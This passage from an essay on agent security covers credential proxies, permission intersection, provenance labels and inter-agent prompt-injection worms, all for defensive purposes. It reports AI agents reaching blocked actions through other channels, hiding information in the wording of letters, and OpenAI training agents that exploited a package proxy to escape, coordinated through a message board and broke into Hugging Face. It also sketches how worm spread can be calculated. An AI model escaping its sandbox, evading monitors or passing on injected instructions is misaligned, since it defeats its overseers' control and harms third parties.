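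Because a whole team shares the agent, Microsoft also adjusts the agent's tools, memory and credentials to the person making the request. The agent never has more permissions than that person, and it can have fewer. This addresses a problem Pirch and colleagues found in all four agents they tested, which let one user obtain another's secret.

### Trust, policy and meaning

A mediator adds to the trusted computing base, and new security software is often less reliable than the boundary it supplements. Anthropic found that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors in its products were reliable, while its own proxy failed. AgentKernel would add a registry, a local security service, three adapters and language models that classify text. Zou and colleagues leave those models out of their formal list of trusted components, but later concede that they belong there because a wrong classification can let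 an attack through.

The case for credential proxies is fairly strong. Without a proxy, the firm must trust every program in the agent's environment that can read the token. Tracekit Box has about 25,600 lines of code, excluding tests, which is far less to review than everything a coding agent might install. But a proxy that holds many credentials is also a more valuable target, so it should do as little else as possible. *AgenticOS* suggests dividing its policy layer into separately isolated components for the same reason.

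Language models need a different safeguard. If a model can only refuse actions that fixed rules already allow, its mistakes may block legitimate work but can't grant new permissions. The fixed rules would then have to be strict enough on their own.

Someone also has to write those rules correctly. Zou and colleagues admit that they haven't worked out who should set an agent's limits or how to check them. Their partial answer is to combine the limits set by the developer, the operator and the current context:

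`S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx`

The agent gets only the permissions that all three allow, so one careless policy can't override the others. This doesn't help if all three allow the assistant to write to anyone. AgentKernel also takes the intersection when a task combines several skills, which can be too strict. If one skill may only read files and another may only send mail, they share no permissions, so the combined task can do neither. This would protect the payroll file, but it would also prevent the accountant from sending it to the auditors.

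Even a correct rule must cover every route to the same effect. Microsoft recently found that its agent could perform a blocked action through another execution channel. Similarly, the coding agents in Li and colleagues' experiment wrote to a file through the shell. For email, it is easier to cover every route with a rule at the mail gateway than with a rule in each tool, provided the agent can send mail only through that gateway.

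Checking the meaning of a text is harder than checking a file path against a rule, because it takes judgment to decide, for example, whether a letter reveals someone's salary. Claude Code's automatic approval system relies on such judgments and, according to Anthropic, catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user asked for. An agent can also hide information in a letter by choosing between two acceptable phrasings, and no reader would find anything wrong.

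Labels avoid much of this difficulty because they record where text came from, so the system doesn't have to understand the text. However, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs the line between sources, so that the system gives a memory based on untrusted text too trusted a label.

The firm can use a cruder rule for the payroll file. Once the assistant opens the file, everything it sends in that session counts as payroll data, however it words the message. The accountant can still use the assistant to write to the auditors, and the assistant can answer strangers in a new session that has no access to the file or to memories from the earlier session. The rule would be too restrictive if every document were secret, but payroll files are few and easy to identify.

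### Instructions that pass between agents

Mediation around one agent may still miss harm that spreads through many agents. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which agents used for training and evaluation began looking for a way onto the internet in April 2026. By late May, he writes, they had exploited previously unknown flaws in a package proxy, their only permitted route out. They used the proxy as a message board to divide up work, and later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

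Part of this was an ordinary failure of isolation. The proxy had exploitable flaws, and Green criticizes OpenAI for not acting when a team first saw the message board and for leaving a known kernel flaw unpatched. His broader argument concerns what agents can do to one another through a shared service. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he writes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. Personal agents could pass instructions the same way through e-mail, chat and shared documents. An injected message that made each agent pass it on would then be a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next.

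OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on such messages, although Green knew of no case outside a laboratory. The firm could give its coding agent read-only access to a package cache, so that the agent couldn't leave instructions there. It can't restrict its e-mail assistant in the same way, because that assistant's job is to write e-mails, which other firms' assistants may read.

Limiting the number of letters an assistant can send would help even if every content check failed. If a captured assistant writes to `n` other agents and each has a probability `p` of being captured, the worm tends to spread when `n × p` is greater than 1. At the 0.1% success rate that Anthropic reports for a single attempt, each captured assistant would have to write to more than 1,000 agents. An attacker who refined the message against a widely used model might succeed far more often, and at a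 10% success rate, eleven recipients would be enough. A daily limit on letters to new recipients wouldn't stop such a worm, but it would slow the spread and give people time to notice. A gateway can enforce the limit exactly, without reading the letters.
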